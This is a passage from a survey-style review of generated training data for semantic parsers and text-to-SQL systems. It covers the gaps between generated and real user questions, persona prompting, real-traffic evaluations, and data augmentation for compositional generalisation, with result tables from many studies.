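SemanticAgent led to the best parser, although the judge accepted the smallest share of its pairs. By these measures, about 84% of its pairs both ran and matched, compared with 92% for OmniSQL's method, so SemanticAgent's advantage on BIRD is hard to attribute to fewer wrong pairs. Its queries were more complex and varied, which may have helped the parser and made the pairs harder to judge.

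The figures are more favourable to SemanticAgent on Spider 2.0-SQLite, where the databases are harder to query. In about 46% of its pairs, the query ran and matched the question, compared with 32% for OmniSQL's method. The parser trained on SemanticAgent's pairs scored 9.3%, against 7.1% for the one trained on OmniSQL's. With a 14-billion-parameter model, however, training on SemanticAgent's pairs gave a lower score on Spider's test set than training on OmniSQL's (86.3% against 88.2%).

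Gao and colleagues did not test a version without the checks and repairs, which took 74.3% of the computing time used to generate the data, or roughly 2,100 of 2,880 GPU hours. In the same total time, they could have generated nearly four times as many unchecked pairs. Comparing that larger set with the checked one would show whether the checks and repairs are worth the computing time.

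## What happens when generated questions differ from those of real users?

A generated question can match its query and still be of little use for training. Hardly anyone at the college would ask for "the number of courses whose day is not Friday and whose teacher is not Lind". And a student looking for the largest course might type "biggest class?", which a parser trained only on the wording "course that has the largest enrolled" may misinterpret. Filters that check whether a question matches its query can't detect either problem.

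### The logical gap and the language gap

Herzig and Berant (2019), in *Don't paraphrase, detect!*, separated these two problems and measured each. Like the generator of Wang and colleagues, their analysis splits the probability of a question-program pair into how often users need the program and how likely they are to word it in a particular way. The logical gap is the difference between the programs a generator produces and those that real requests need. The language gap is the difference between how generated questions and real users word the same program.

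Herzig and Berant repeated the Overnight procedure for GeoQuery and for Scholar, a dataset of questions about academic publications. In this procedure, a grammar generates stiff sentences paired with their programs, and paid workers reword the sentences. The table shows the percentage of examples that used each operation.

| Operation | GeoQuery, human | GeoQuery, generated | Scholar, human | Scholar, generated |
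|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation ("state with no rivers") | 1 | 55 | 1 | 57 |
| Largest or latest ("the longest river") | 27 | 14 | 18 | 8 |
| Counting | 10 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| Exactly two conditions | 19 | 80 | 42 | 78 |

Many programs were also missing. The grammar produced every program up to a chosen depth, meaning the number of levels of rules it could apply. At depth 5, it produced 4,480 examples for GeoQuery, which covered the program patterns of 77% of the human questions. At depth 7, it covered 94% but produced 2.1 million examples. Rewording them all would have cost about $125,000 at the six cents each that Herzig and Berant paid. But stopping at depth 5 hurt accuracy, because the parser did much worse on patterns it had not seen. It answered 79% of GeoQuery questions correctly when their pattern was in the generated data and 11% when it was not. On Scholar, the figures were 66% and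 5%.

Some generated programs were valid but pointless, such as one that adds up the publication years of all papers on semantic parsing. Herzig and Berant judged 31 of 100 randomly chosen GeoQuery examples unlikely to come from a real user.

To measure the language gap separately, researchers took the programs of the human questions, used the grammar to generate a stiff sentence for each, and asked 12 graduate students to reword those sentences. Only the wording now differed from the human questions. Accuracy fell from 86.3% to 77.7% on GeoQuery and from 83.4% to 73.5% on Scholar. The students were told to change the wording substantially, but a rewording can be correct and still stay close to the stiff sentence. For "river that traverses california and that has the largest length", a paid worker wrote "What river that traverses California has the largest length?" The human question in the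 dataset was "What is the longest river in California?"

With the full Overnight procedure, accuracy was 61.9% on GeoQuery and 40.8% on Scholar. The language gap therefore accounts for about 9 of the 24 points lost on GeoQuery and 10 of the 43 lost on Scholar. Most of the remaining loss probably comes from the logical gap, although the paid workers may also have written worse rewordings than the students.

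A developer who tested the parser on more generated data would not have seen any of this, because every parser in the study scored above 80% on held-out examples from the same source as its training data.

### Labelling real questions

Herzig and Berant's remedy, GrAnno, starts with real questions that have no programs, such as those logged by a prototype. For each question, software finds the five most similar sentences from the grammar, and a paid worker picks the one with the same meaning, if there is one. If a student had typed "biggest class?", the worker might pick "course that has the largest enrolled", and the question would get that sentence's program. Herzig and Berant then train the software on the workers' choices so that it finds better candidates for the remaining questions.

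This method labelled 89% of the questions. It raised accuracy to 72.0% on GeoQuery and 69.2% on Scholar, and cost $155 for the two datasets, compared with $515 for the Overnight rewordings. Because nobody had to reword the grammar's sentences, the grammar could also generate sentences one level deeper.

The test was favourable in that the unlabelled questions were the datasets' own training questions, which matched the test questions in content and style. Questions that people type into a prototype may match later use less closely, and a completely new system has no questions to label.

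### A parser trained without human pairs

Yin, Wieting and colleagues (2021), in *On The Ingredients of an Effective Zero-shot Semantic Parser*, tried to close both gaps without any real questions. Their procedure has five steps:

1. A grammar generates every program up to depth 6, with a stiff sentence for each. It has 46 general rules, compared with about 800 in an earlier system of this kind, and a handful of rules for expressions common in the subject area.
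2. GPT-2, an early language model, computes how probable each sentence is. Among sentences whose programs share a pattern, the system discards any that are about 150 times less probable than the best one. It then keeps the 2,000 most probable patterns at each depth.
3. A version of BART rewords the remaining sentences.
4. A round-trip check, using the parser from the previous round, filters the rewordings.
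5. A new parser trains on the pairs that pass, and the rewording and training are repeated once.

Step 2 addresses the logical gap on the assumption that an improbable sentence usually expresses an improbable request. Wang and colleagues had instead copied the frequencies of SQL constructions from human pairs. Yin and colleagues had no human pairs, so they generated even the validation data, which developers use to decide when to stop training. On Scholar, the grammar produced about 1.7 million examples, selection reduced them to about 5,500, and rewording turned those into 130,000 pairs.

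| Training data | Scholar | GeoQuery |
|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 79.7 | 81.9 |
| Overnight (people reword the sentences) | 41.0 | 55.8 |
| GrAnno (people label real questions) | 68.3 | 69.4 |
| Yin and colleagues (no human pairs) | 75.5 | 74.1 |

The scores are execution accuracies. Yin and colleagues reran the two older methods, so their scores differ slightly from the original ones. The parser trained without human pairs scored higher than both, but was 4.2 points behind the parser trained on human pairs on Scholar and 7.8 behind on GeoQuery. Part of its advantage over the older methods may come from stronger pretrained models, which did not exist when Herzig and Berant designed those methods.

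The human questions also don't fully represent real use. People using an earlier parser wrote Scholar's original questions, but paid workers later added rewordings.

### Covering more programs can lower accuracy

Yin and colleagues varied the number of patterns the system kept at each depth. They tested these versions on the datasets' training and validation questions because there were more of these than test questions. The parser had not used any of them. These are the results for Scholar, in percent.

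| Patterns kept per depth | Human questions covered | Generated pairs with a program that humans asked for | Accuracy | Accuracy on covered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 79.4 | 14.5 | 74.0 | 82.3 |
| 1,000 | 88.0 | 9.4 | 75.9 | 81.4 |
| 2,000 | 90.6 | 7.5 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| 4,000 | 91.9 | 4.9 | 78.4 | 83.2 |
| 8,000 | 92.0 | 2.9 | 75.5 | 79.8 |

The second column shows coverage before rewording, and the last column shows accuracy on only the questions whose program patterns remained in the training data after rewording and filtering. Coverage rose throughout, but accuracy peaked at 78.4% and then fell to 75.5%. The last increase, from 4,000 to 8,000 patterns, added about 128,000 pairs but only 0.1 points of coverage. Nearly all the new pairs were for programs that nobody in the dataset had asked for. Accuracy also fell on covered questions, so the extra pairs seem to have made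 the parser worse at programs that were still in its training data.

Yin and colleagues attribute the harm largely to bad rewordings. About a third of their generated examples were unlikely requests, such as a request for a mountain whose elevation equals the length of the Colorado River. BART reworded only about 30% of the unlikely sentences correctly, compared with 70% of the likely ones. At those rates, the unlikely third would produce more than half of all wrong rewordings. The round-trip check also caught errors less effectively in the unlikely examples. Generating programs that differ from those real users need can therefore also make the questions less faithful to their programs.

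The fall on Scholar is a little larger than the usual variation between training runs, so chance may explain some of it. On GeoQuery, accuracy peaked at 72.8% with 2,000 patterns and was about 68% with 4,000 or 8,000, but single runs varied even more. The evidence for selecting likely sentences is stronger. When the system chose examples at random, accuracy was 69.7% on Scholar and 65.5% on GeoQuery, 7 to 8 points lower than with GPT-2's selection. But this experiment can't separate the two gaps, because GPT-2 gives a low probability to both strange requests and strange wording.

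### Better wording for the same programs

Changing the paraphraser is a more direct test of the language gap. Yin and colleagues replaced their paraphraser with one from an earlier system. Both were based on BART, but the earlier one stayed closer to the original sentences. For "State in US and that has the largest area", it produced "The state in US with the largest surface area", while theirs produced "What is the biggest state in US?" Accuracy on Scholar was 77.8% with their more varied paraphraser and 69.9% with the earlier one. On GeoQuery, it was 72.8% with theirs and 62.3% with the earlier one.

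The round-trip check limited how much of this variety reached the parser. In one round that Yin and colleagues examined, it accepted only about 60% of the correct rewordings, and it was especially likely to reject those that turned a statement into a question. Some programs disappeared from the training data because the check rejected all their rewordings. On Scholar, this reduced coverage from 90.6% to 86.1%.

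The rules for local expressions also helped. Some shorten a chain of relations, so that "author that writes paper whose topic is NLP" becomes "author that works on NLP". Others cover comparisons and superlatives, such as "most recent" for the largest publication year. With all of these rules, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 77.8% on Scholar and from 64.5% to 72.8% on GeoQuery.

On Scholar, the rules also let the grammar cover more programs, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from wording. On GeoQuery, coverage hardly changed, so better wording is the more likely explanation. But the rules skewed the GeoQuery data. GPT-2 scored phrases such as "city in US" so highly that links of this kind appeared in over 30% of the selected examples, compared with about 8% of the human questions.

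Whoever writes these rules must know both the formal language and how users talk. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that writing them requires a user study or a sample of real questions. Their parser needed human knowledge of the subject, though no labelled pairs. They argue that writing a few rules still takes less work than labelling the many examples needed to teach the same expressions.

### Reworded test sentences can be misleading

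*Genie*, a toolkit for building parsers for virtual assistants, provides another comparison of stiff and reworded training data. A typical command is "when I modify a file in Dropbox, send a Slack message". Campagna, Xu and colleagues (2019) wrote more than 1,100 templates for individual functions and 145 for combining them. The templates produced 1.7 million commands, each paired with its program, and paid workers reworded a sample of them into 24,451 new commands.

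The researchers trained the same parser on each kind of data separately and on both together. One test consisted of 1,274 reworded commands with combinations of functions that were absent from training. The other two were meant to be closer to real use. For the "cheat sheet" test, workers saw example phrases for 15 services, then had the phrases taken away and were asked to write commands they would find useful. For the last test, the researchers took descriptions that people had written for their own automations on the website IFTTT and edited them into complete commands. Each score is the percentage of commands that the parser translated into the right program.

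| Training data | Reworded commands | Cheat sheet | IFTTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar-made only | 48 | 53 | 51 |
| Reworded only | 82 | 46 | 49 |
| Both | 87 | 62 | 63 |

Grammar-made data did far worse than reworded data on reworded commands, but slightly better on the more realistic tests. The two-point difference on IFTTT is only about two of its 113 commands, and the seven-point difference on the cheat sheet test is about 16 of 227, so the safest conclusion is that reworded data lost its large advantage when the test commands came from a different source.

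Campagna and colleagues say that combining the two helps because the grammar-made data contains many more combinations of functions, while the rewordings contain more natural language. Each kind of data therefore narrows a different one of the two gaps. The best parser still scored 24 to 25 points lower on the realistic tests than on reworded commands.

An older dataset for the same assistant was even more misleading. A parser trained on it scored 95% on rewordings of familiar programs but about 40% on more realistic commands.

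### Real requests that contain private details

Logs of real requests often contain names, appointments and addresses, which a company may not be able to use for training. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Resource and Privacy Constraints in Semantic Parsing Through Data Augmentation*, tested a way around this with 30 human-labelled requests and 300 unlabelled ones. A parser trained on the labelled requests turned each unlabelled one into a stiff sentence with a fixed structure, so that software could reliably find and replace private details. GPT-3 then wrote 20 natural versions of the sentence, and the system kept the best one. The parser's mistakes mattered less than usual because GPT-3 wrote new wording to match whatever program the parser produced.

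One round of this raised exact-match accuracy from 6.8% to 13.4% on ATIS, a set of flight queries, and from 13.2% to 15.5% on SMCalFlow, a set of calendar requests. Three rounds raised it to 17.3% on ATIS and 17.6% on SMCalFlow. Replacing the private details lowered accuracy by less than a point on SMCalFlow.

The real requests contributed little. In another version, a language model invented the stiff sentences from the 30 pairs alone, and one round of this did just as well (13.7% and 15.9%). After three rounds, the version with real requests was ahead by 0.6 and 1.5 points, much less than the variation between different sets of 30 pairs. The method discards the users' wording, so the requests can help only with the logical gap.

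With 90 human pairs for ATIS or 100 for SMCalFlow, one round of the method no longer helped. On SMCalFlow, the generated requests were easier than real ones. The parser recovered the program for nearly a third of them, but was right on only 15% of real requests. The generated requests whose programs it recovered were mostly trivial, such as "Hello! How are you?"

### Personas and prompted styles

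A newer remedy is to tell the language model that writes the questions who is asking them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Business Logic-Driven Text-to-SQL Data Synthesis for Business Intelligence*, did this for a company's Salesforce database with 710 tables. GPT-5 invented 20 job roles, listed typical work situations for each, and broke these down into tasks. It then wrote queries for the tasks and turned the queries into questions that suited the role.

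Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the questions for realism and for how well they matched their queries, on a scale from 25% to 100%.

| Version | Realism | Match with the query |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.3 | 90.9 |
| Without roles and tasks | 63.4 | 94.6 |
| Also without control of difficulty | 48.6 | 94.7 |

Without the roles and tasks, the questions matched their queries slightly better but were much less realistic. Judging the datasets only by this match would therefore have favoured the ones least like real work.

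The realism grades are harder to interpret. Three computer science graduate students, not sales staff, agreed that over 98% of a sample of 100 questions were realistic. Liu and colleagues didn't compare the questions with any that the company's employees had asked. They designed the data to test parsers and didn't train one on it, so it is unknown whether the extra realism would improve a parser.

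Personas do not guarantee varied wording. In *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025), persona-based prompts for general assistants were less diverse than two human-written sets on every measure. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) report that language models still write stylistically flat user prompts by default. They found that a structured list of a persona's habits preserved a prompt's meaning better than a free-text description did, and that the two had a similar effect on style. The nine question styles that Li and colleagues used for SynSQL-2.5M also vary the wording, but they don't imitate any particular group of users.

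A model can learn users' style directly from real utterances. *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), which studies the simpler task of recognising what a user wants, prompts a model to rewrite real utterances in its own clear and detailed language. It then trains another model on the resulting pairs to do the reverse, turning a language model's sentence into something a person might type. This requires real utterances but no labels for them.

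### Tests against real traffic

Few text-to-SQL benchmarks contain questions from real users. One exception is the football dataset in *Evaluating the Data Model Robustness of Text-to-SQL Systems* (2024), whose questions came from users of a working system before and during the 2022 World Cup. Companies have far more data, but *BenchPress* (2025) notes that they cannot publish their query logs. It also shows that accuracy falls sharply when models move from public benchmarks to a company's queries. Differences in the questions may not explain the whole fall, because company databases are also harder to query.

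The most direct recent evidence comes from a study of car search, *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues, 2026). Its parser translates a search into values for up to 47 fields. The researchers used six language models and nine families of persona prompts to generate 118,098 pairs of searches and field values. For comparison, they had 1,214 human-annotated queries and 15,304 queries from real traffic.

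Adding personality traits to the prompt improved the parser in all four matched comparisons, but instructions about syntax, not the personality traits, moved the generated queries towards real traffic. The researchers also measured the distance between each generated dataset and a set of human queries, without using labels. Datasets closer to the human queries produced better parsers, with a rank correlation of −0.917 between distance and the parser's score. This is much stronger than the average correlations that Chen and Zhong found for text-to-SQL. However, the people who wrote the human queries were given a search to express, so the measure may work less well on real traffic.

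The extra variety also introduced errors. Of the 927 queries that every parser got wrong, a group of language models labelled 37% as hallucinated. Ventirozos and colleagues conclude that variety helps only when the query stays faithful to the intended search.

Evidence from document search suggests that both gaps persist with recent models. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, compared 1,851 questions generated by Google's Gemini Notebook with 322 that students had submitted in a survey for a university chatbot. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' 6.8, and a typical student question was "Timetable?". Class schedules were the topic of 27% of the students' questions but 8% of the generated ones. The search software placed the right document among its top five results for 82–90% of the generated questions, but only 53–55% of the students'. Always returning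 the same five popular pages would have done as well on the students' questions.

Those scores cover only the questions that a single document could answer. The other 49% of the students' questions were ambiguous or required personal or live information. Generators that start from a document or a query normally miss these questions because they only write questions that already have an answer. A parser for the college database could train on millions of generated pairs that include no question like "Is Optics hard?", which no query on its two tables can answer.

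## Does generated data help with new combinations of known parts?

Even a generator that imitates real requests well will miss many programs, because parts can combine in far more ways than any dataset can cover. A parser therefore needs compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of known parts. Training on generated pairs can improve this ability, sometimes by a large margin, but some of the improvement may come from pairs that contain the test programs or very similar ones.

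### How a parser can know the parts and miss the combination

Suppose the training data for the college database contains only two kinds of question. One kind is like "How many courses meet on Friday?" and the other like "Which courses does Smith teach?":

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM courses WHERE day = 'Friday'

SELECT courses.title
FROM courses JOIN teachers ON courses.teacher_id = teachers.teacher_id
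WHERE teachers.name = 'Smith'
```

A user then asks, "How many courses does Smith teach?" The parser has seen the count, the join and the condition on the teacher's name. But every training query with a join began with `SELECT courses.title`, so the parser may have learned to begin that way whenever a question names a teacher. Doing so causes no errors on the training data, so training doesn't correct it. The parser may list Smith's courses instead of counting them.

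Generated pairs could help by supplying the missing combination. If one of them is "How many courses does Lind teach?", the parser only has to change the name. They could also help by supplying other combinations, such as a question about the average enrolment in Lind's courses. With enough of these, the parser has to learn to choose the start of the query and the join separately.

Only the second effect would help with programs that the generator never produces. Researchers can isolate it by keeping the test structures out of both the generated and the human data. Counting how many test programs the generator produced is an easier but weaker check. Seeing the right structure during training can matter a great deal. Herzig and Berant's parser failed on most questions whose program pattern was missing from its training data.

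### Recombining human examples

*Data Recombination for Neural Semantic Parsing* (Jia and Liang, 2016) describes an early method that builds paired rules from human examples by replacing each state's name with a slot in both the question and its program. From "what states border texas?" and "what is the highest mountain in ohio?", the method can put "texas" in the second question's slot to produce "what is the highest mountain in texas?" with the right program.

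Another rule fills the slot with a whole phrase. Since "states border texas" also describes states, the software can generate "what is the highest mountain in states border texas?", which is clumsy but still matches its program. A third rule joins two unrelated examples end to end.

With all three rules, accuracy on the standard train-test split of GeoQuery rose from 85.0% to 89.3%. Swapping names alone raised it only to 85.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from the rules that make longer examples, even though most of those examples don't resemble the test questions.

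Jia and Liang examined this further with an invented language. Every test example applied two relations in a row, as in "the capital of the largest neighbour of" some place. Extra training examples with four relations helped more than extra examples with two. None of the longer examples could appear in the test, so the parser must have learned something about how the parts combine. The language was extremely regular, so a parser for real questions may not benefit as much.

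### Swapping fragments, with and without errors

Andreas (2019), in *Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation*, proposed a rule that requires no grammar. If two fragments occur in the same context once, either may replace the other anywhere. A fragment can include words from the question and the matching symbols from the query. These three pairs are enough for an example:

| Question | Query |
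|---|---|
| What is the title of the largest course? | `SELECT title FROM courses ORDER BY enrolled DESC LIMIT 1` |
| What is the day of the largest course? | `SELECT day FROM courses ORDER BY enrolled DESC LIMIT 1` |
| What is the title of course 103? | `SELECT title FROM courses WHERE course_id = 103` |

The top two pairs differ only in "title" and "day", so the rule treats these as interchangeable. Swapping them in the last pair gives "What is the day of course 103?" and the query `SELECT day FROM courses WHERE course_id = 103`, which is a correct new pair.

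The rule fails when two fragments are interchangeable in one context but not in another. On GeoQuery, it replaced "capital" with "area" and produced "what is the population of the area of the largest state", paired with a query for a city whose name is a number. It also produced examples with a made-up river called Florida and a made-up state called West Wyoming.

On GeoQuery's stricter query split, the generated pairs raised exact match from 39% to 49%. They made no difference on the usual split, or on either split of Scholar, whose queries have less nesting and share fewer parts.

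The effect was much larger on SCAN, an artificial dataset for translating commands into sequences of actions. In one experiment, the training data includes longer commands such as "walk left twice", but "jump" appears only by itself. The model is then tested on longer commands that contain "jump". Accuracy was 0% without generated data and 87% after Andreas added 395 generated examples to the original 12,620.

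### Five thousand varied pairs instead of a million

Oren, Herzig and Berant (2021) ran the strictest test in *Finding needles in a haystack*. They used questions about six subjects, including hotels and books, paired with programs in ThingTalk, the language of the Genie toolkit. They had 1,619 human training pairs and 5.8 million pairs generated from a grammar.

To split the data, the researchers replaced every table, property, operator and value in a program with a general label, which produced a template. On the college database, a query for the titles of Friday courses and one for the names of Physics teachers would have the same template, because each selects one column under one condition. All programs with the same template had to go on the same side of the split. The test set contained 20 templates, none of which appeared in the human or generated training pairs.

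The grammar's pairs covered 251 templates, but very unevenly. Oren and colleagues therefore chose a template before choosing a pair. If $p(T)$ is the share of the pool with template $T$, and $c(T)$ is the number of pairs that have it, the probability of drawing a particular pair is

$$q_\alpha = \frac{p(T)^\alpha}{\sum_{T'} p(T')^\alpha} \cdot \frac{1}{c(T)}$$

Every pair is equally likely to be chosen when $\alpha$ is 1, and every template is equally likely when $\alpha$ is 0. Suppose a pool of 1,000 pairs has three templates, with 900, 90 and 10 pairs. The rarest template is chosen 1% of the time when $\alpha$ is 1, about 7% when $\alpha$ is 0.5, and 33% when $\alpha$ is 0. Accuracy on new templates rose gradually as $\alpha$ fell.

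Another method worked with smaller pieces. At each step, it added the program that most increased the entropy of the selected set,

$$H = -\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the frequency of a small piece $c$ of a program's tree. Entropy is high when many different pieces occur about equally often.

In each experiment, the parser trained first on the selected pairs and then on the human ones. The table shows exact match in percent, averaged over several runs.

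| Generated pairs | New templates | Familiar templates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1 | 81.2 |
| 5,000 at random | 22.2 | 78.9 |
| 1 million at random | 37.7 | 85.0 |
| 5,000 with varied templates | 41.4 | 83.4 |
| 5,000 with varied pieces | 27.0 | 81.1 |
| 120,000 with varied templates | 43.0 | 84.4 |
| 120,000 with varied pieces | 40.2 | 84.6 |

The 5,000 pairs with varied templates did at least as well on new templates as a million random pairs. Their lead of 3.7 points is not much larger than the variation between runs, and the two were almost level on the development set (36.1% and 36.5%). Counting the human pairs, the 5,000 varied pairs contained 258 templates, compared with 223 for the million random pairs and 77 for 5,000 random pairs.

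Oren and colleagues also tried Andreas's substitution rule, which brought no gain (19.7%). The rule was limited to 33 human templates, while the grammar could generate structures that no annotator had used.

These results are good evidence that generated pairs can teach a parser to recombine known parts, but the parser still failed on more than half of the new templates. None of the sampled errors from the parser trained on 5,000 varied pairs involved a malformed structure, compared with 26% of those from the parser trained on the million random pairs. Most of the first parser's errors were mismatches between the question and the program, such as a missing filter or sort.

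Variety also can't supply parts that the generator lacks. *GLARE* (2026) tested a parser trained on pairs from templates. The parser correctly answered every test question that required one of two new arrangements of familiar SQL parts, but none that required any of five constructions absent from its templates, such as `CASE` expressions. It still produced queries that ran for these questions, so a user would have received a wrong answer instead of an error message.

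### Should generated programs follow the training frequencies?

Wang and colleagues' generator learned from the human data how often to use each grammar rule. This can be a disadvantage when the test requires programs that don't appear in the training data. If no training program applies "most" to a river, the learned probability of that combination is zero, so the generator never produces it.

Yao and Koller (2024), in *Simple and effective data augmentation for compositional generalization*, compared three ways of setting the probabilities of the grammar rules used to sample programs. They learned the probabilities from the training programs, made every rule for a symbol equally likely, or learned the probabilities from the test programs. The third method would be impossible in practice, but it gives a rough upper limit on performance. T5 then turned the sampled programs into sentences.

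| Probabilities | GeoQuery, new templates | GeoQuery, longer programs | COGS | SCAN, longer outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No generated data | 79.9 | 50.5 | 91.0 | 4.4 |
| From training programs | 84.3 | 72.1 | 92.9 | 8.1 |
| Equal | 87.6 | 73.7 | 95.9 | 60.5 |
| From test programs | 88.2 | 74.1 | 99.3 | 60.5 |

The GeoQuery scores are execution accuracy, and the others are exact match. COGS is an artificial dataset of English sentences and logical forms. Its hardest examples include long chains of phrases, such as "a block in a house on a towel in a tin". The training data has at most two such phrases in a row, while the test examples have three to twelve. On these examples, equal probabilities raised accuracy from 24.1% to 87.8%, while probabilities based on training frequencies raised it only to 51.2%.

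Wang and colleagues had found the opposite on GeoQuery's query split, where learned probabilities did better than equal ones. The grammars may explain the disagreement, because Yao and Koller used a query language whose rules distinguish cities, states and rivers, so even random choices often make sense. Yao and Koller also generated up to 30,000 programs for 544 human training pairs, whereas Wang and colleagues generated three for each human pair. With so few samples, choosing likely programs may matter more.

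On CFQ, a dataset of questions about films and companies, all three versions raised accuracy from 79.1% to only 81–82%. The grammar for CFQ often produced programs with redundant conditions. Accuracy reached 88.6% when Yao and Koller used real programs from the development set and generated only the questions, so better programs would probably have helped.

The model that writes the questions also learns from the human pairs, so it has the same problem with new combinations as the parser. Given a GeoQuery program that finds which river runs through the state with the most cities, T5 wrote "what state has the most cities", a question from its training data that leaves out the river. A generated program can therefore be exactly right while its question fails to teach the parser how people would ask for it.

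Yao and Koller also trained the parser on the same pairs in two ways, either mixing generated and original pairs or pretraining on the generated pairs and finishing with the original ones. The earlier dispute about mixing lacked this comparison. On GeoQuery's new templates, mixing lowered exact match from 73.9% to 22.4%, while pretraining raised it to 79.3%. On SCAN's longer outputs, mixing did far better than pretraining (60.5% against 15.9%). Finishing with human pairs can correct errors learned from bad generated questions, which would help on GeoQuery. But SCAN's original training data contains only short outputs, so finishing with it may make the parser lose the ability to produce long ones.

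### Generating longer programs

*Align and Augment* (Cazzaro, Locatelli and Quattoni, 2024) introduces ARCHER, a system designed partly for tests whose programs are longer than any in training. ARCHER learns from examples in which people have linked each word of the question to the matching symbol in the program.

A simple probabilistic model generates a new question and program together, one linked pair of word and symbol at a time. It can't stop until the sequence reaches a chosen minimum length. The program's symbols come out in the order of the English words, so a second model, mBART, rearranges them and sometimes corrects other mistakes.

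These are the exact-match scores on the English data, in percent:

| Training data | GeoQuery, new queries | GeoQuery, longer programs | ATIS, new queries | ATIS, longer programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs only | 72.4 | 27.5 | 62.2 | 28.7 |
| With fragment swapping | 87.6 | 29.2 | 61.1 | 27.7 |
| With ARCHER | 82.1 | 46.3 | 63.3 | 29.8 |

Andreas's simpler rule did better than ARCHER on GeoQuery's new queries, but it hardly helped with longer programs. ARCHER's advantage on longer programs is consistent with Jia and Liang's finding that longer examples help. Neither method helped much on ATIS, the set of flight queries. On the usual split of GeoQuery, ARCHER lowered accuracy by a point, perhaps because its errors outweighed the small benefit of new combinations.

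Two annotators judged only 43% of a sample of ARCHER's GeoQuery pairs correct, and 40% of the pairs from fragment swapping. Andreas had judged 98% of a sample from fragment swapping accurate. Cazzaro and colleagues used a different query language and took equal numbers of examples of each length, which may explain some of the difference. If their lower figures are right, new combinations can help a parser even when more than half of the pairs contain a mistake.

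### Filling the gaps in BIRD

Most of these experiments used small or artificial datasets. In *COAL-SQL*, Cai and colleagues applied the idea to BIRD by looking for query structures that the human data lacks. They reduce each query to its skeleton:

```text
query:     SELECT title FROM courses WHERE enrolled > 50 ORDER BY title
skeleton:  SELECT _ FROM _ WHERE _ > number ORDER BY _
```

They started with 3,000 human pairs from BIRD and took candidate skeletons from SynSQL-2.5M. An embedding model turned each skeleton into a vector $z$, and the distance between two skeletons was one minus the similarity of their vectors. The selection algorithm repeatedly picks the candidate $k$ with the largest distance to its nearest neighbour among the skeletons already covered:

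$$\Delta(k) = \min_{k' \in \text{human} \,\cup\, \text{selected}} \left(1 - z(k) \cdot z(k')\right)$$

Suppose candidates A, B and C are 0.30, 0.28 and 0.15 away from the nearest human skeleton, and A and B are 0.02 apart. The algorithm picks A first. B is now 0.02 from a covered skeleton, so it picks C next, unless C is also close to A. Before selection, a filter removes skeletons unlike almost all other candidates, because they may be parsing mistakes.

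A language model then wrote at most one pair for each of 3,500 selected skeletons, using BIRD's training databases. During reinforcement learning, the system looked up 6,144 more practice questions with skeletons similar to those the parser was getting wrong. This brought the total to 12,644 examples.

To show that query structure matters, Cai and colleagues trained one model on 3,000 random BIRD pairs and another on 3,000 pairs without aggregation, such as counts and averages. The second model did worse with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, especially on questions that required aggregation. This supports covering more structures in the training data, but it does not test whether a model can recombine known parts, because the second training set left out aggregation entirely.

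The full *COAL-SQL* method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on BIRD's development set from 50.9% to 64.9%, one point above OmniSQL, which was trained on 2.5 million pairs. The comparison somewhat favors *COAL-SQL* because its skeletons came from OmniSQL's data. Other recent work also reports gains from small, targeted datasets. *EvolSQL* (2026) reports better results on BIRD than earlier generated data gave, using one-eighteenth as many examples. In *Skeletons Matter*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025) find the skeletons a particular model often gets wrong and generate 10,000 pairs from these and similar new ones.

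The other versions of *COAL-SQL* help to separate the choice of data from the training method:

| Version | BIRD | Spider (test) | ScienceBenchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.9 | 85.3 | 53.9 |
| Random skeletons instead of selected ones | 64.4 | 83.4 | 49.8 |
| Random practice questions | 64.3 | 83.8 | 48.2 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 63.2 | 84.7 | 49.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on all the data | 60.5 | 82.3 | 48.5 |
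| Supervised fine-tuning on the 3,000 human pairs | 55.8 | 81.5 | 46.2 |

Selecting skeletons by distance raised the score on BIRD by only half a point, or about eight questions. The training method made a larger difference, since supervised fine-tuning on all the data scored 4.4 points below the full method. Selection seems to matter more on other databases, with gains of 1.9 points on Spider and 4.1 on ScienceBenchmark, though the ScienceBenchmark gain is only about 12 of 299 questions. The comparison doesn't include a version trained with reinforcement learning on the human pairs alone, so it is unclear how much the generated pairs contribute in total.

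### How much of the gain comes from overlap?

Wang and colleagues' GeoQuery gain is hard to interpret because their generator had produced some of the test queries. The table gives the overlap between test and generated data in two other studies. Andreas's figures are for test examples that also appeared in the generated data, while Yao and Koller's are for test programs that appeared there, whatever the wording of the question.

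| Study and test | Overlap (%) | Accuracy before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Andreas, SCAN, "jump" | 5 | 0 → 87 |
| Andreas, GeoQuery, new SQL queries | 9 | 39 → 49 |
| Andreas, Scholar, usual split | 8 | 57 → 56 |
| Yao and Koller, COGS, equal probabilities | 0.2 | 91.0 → 95.9 |
| Yao and Koller, GeoQuery, training frequencies | 45.5 | 79.9 → 84.3 |
| Yao and Koller, GeoQuery, equal probabilities | 26.5 | 79.9 → 87.6 |
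| Yao and Koller, SCAN, longer outputs, equal probabilities | 100 | 4.4 → 60.5 |

Overlap with the test set could explain most of Andreas's gain on GeoQuery if the parser had previously failed on nearly all the test examples that the rule produced, but it can't explain the 87-point gain on SCAN. On GeoQuery, sampling with equal probabilities also produced fewer of the exact test programs than sampling with training frequencies, yet led to a better parser. It covered every pair of neighbouring symbols in the test programs, while sampling with training frequencies covered 86%. The result for SCAN's longer outputs isn't evidence of recombination, because the generated data included every test program.

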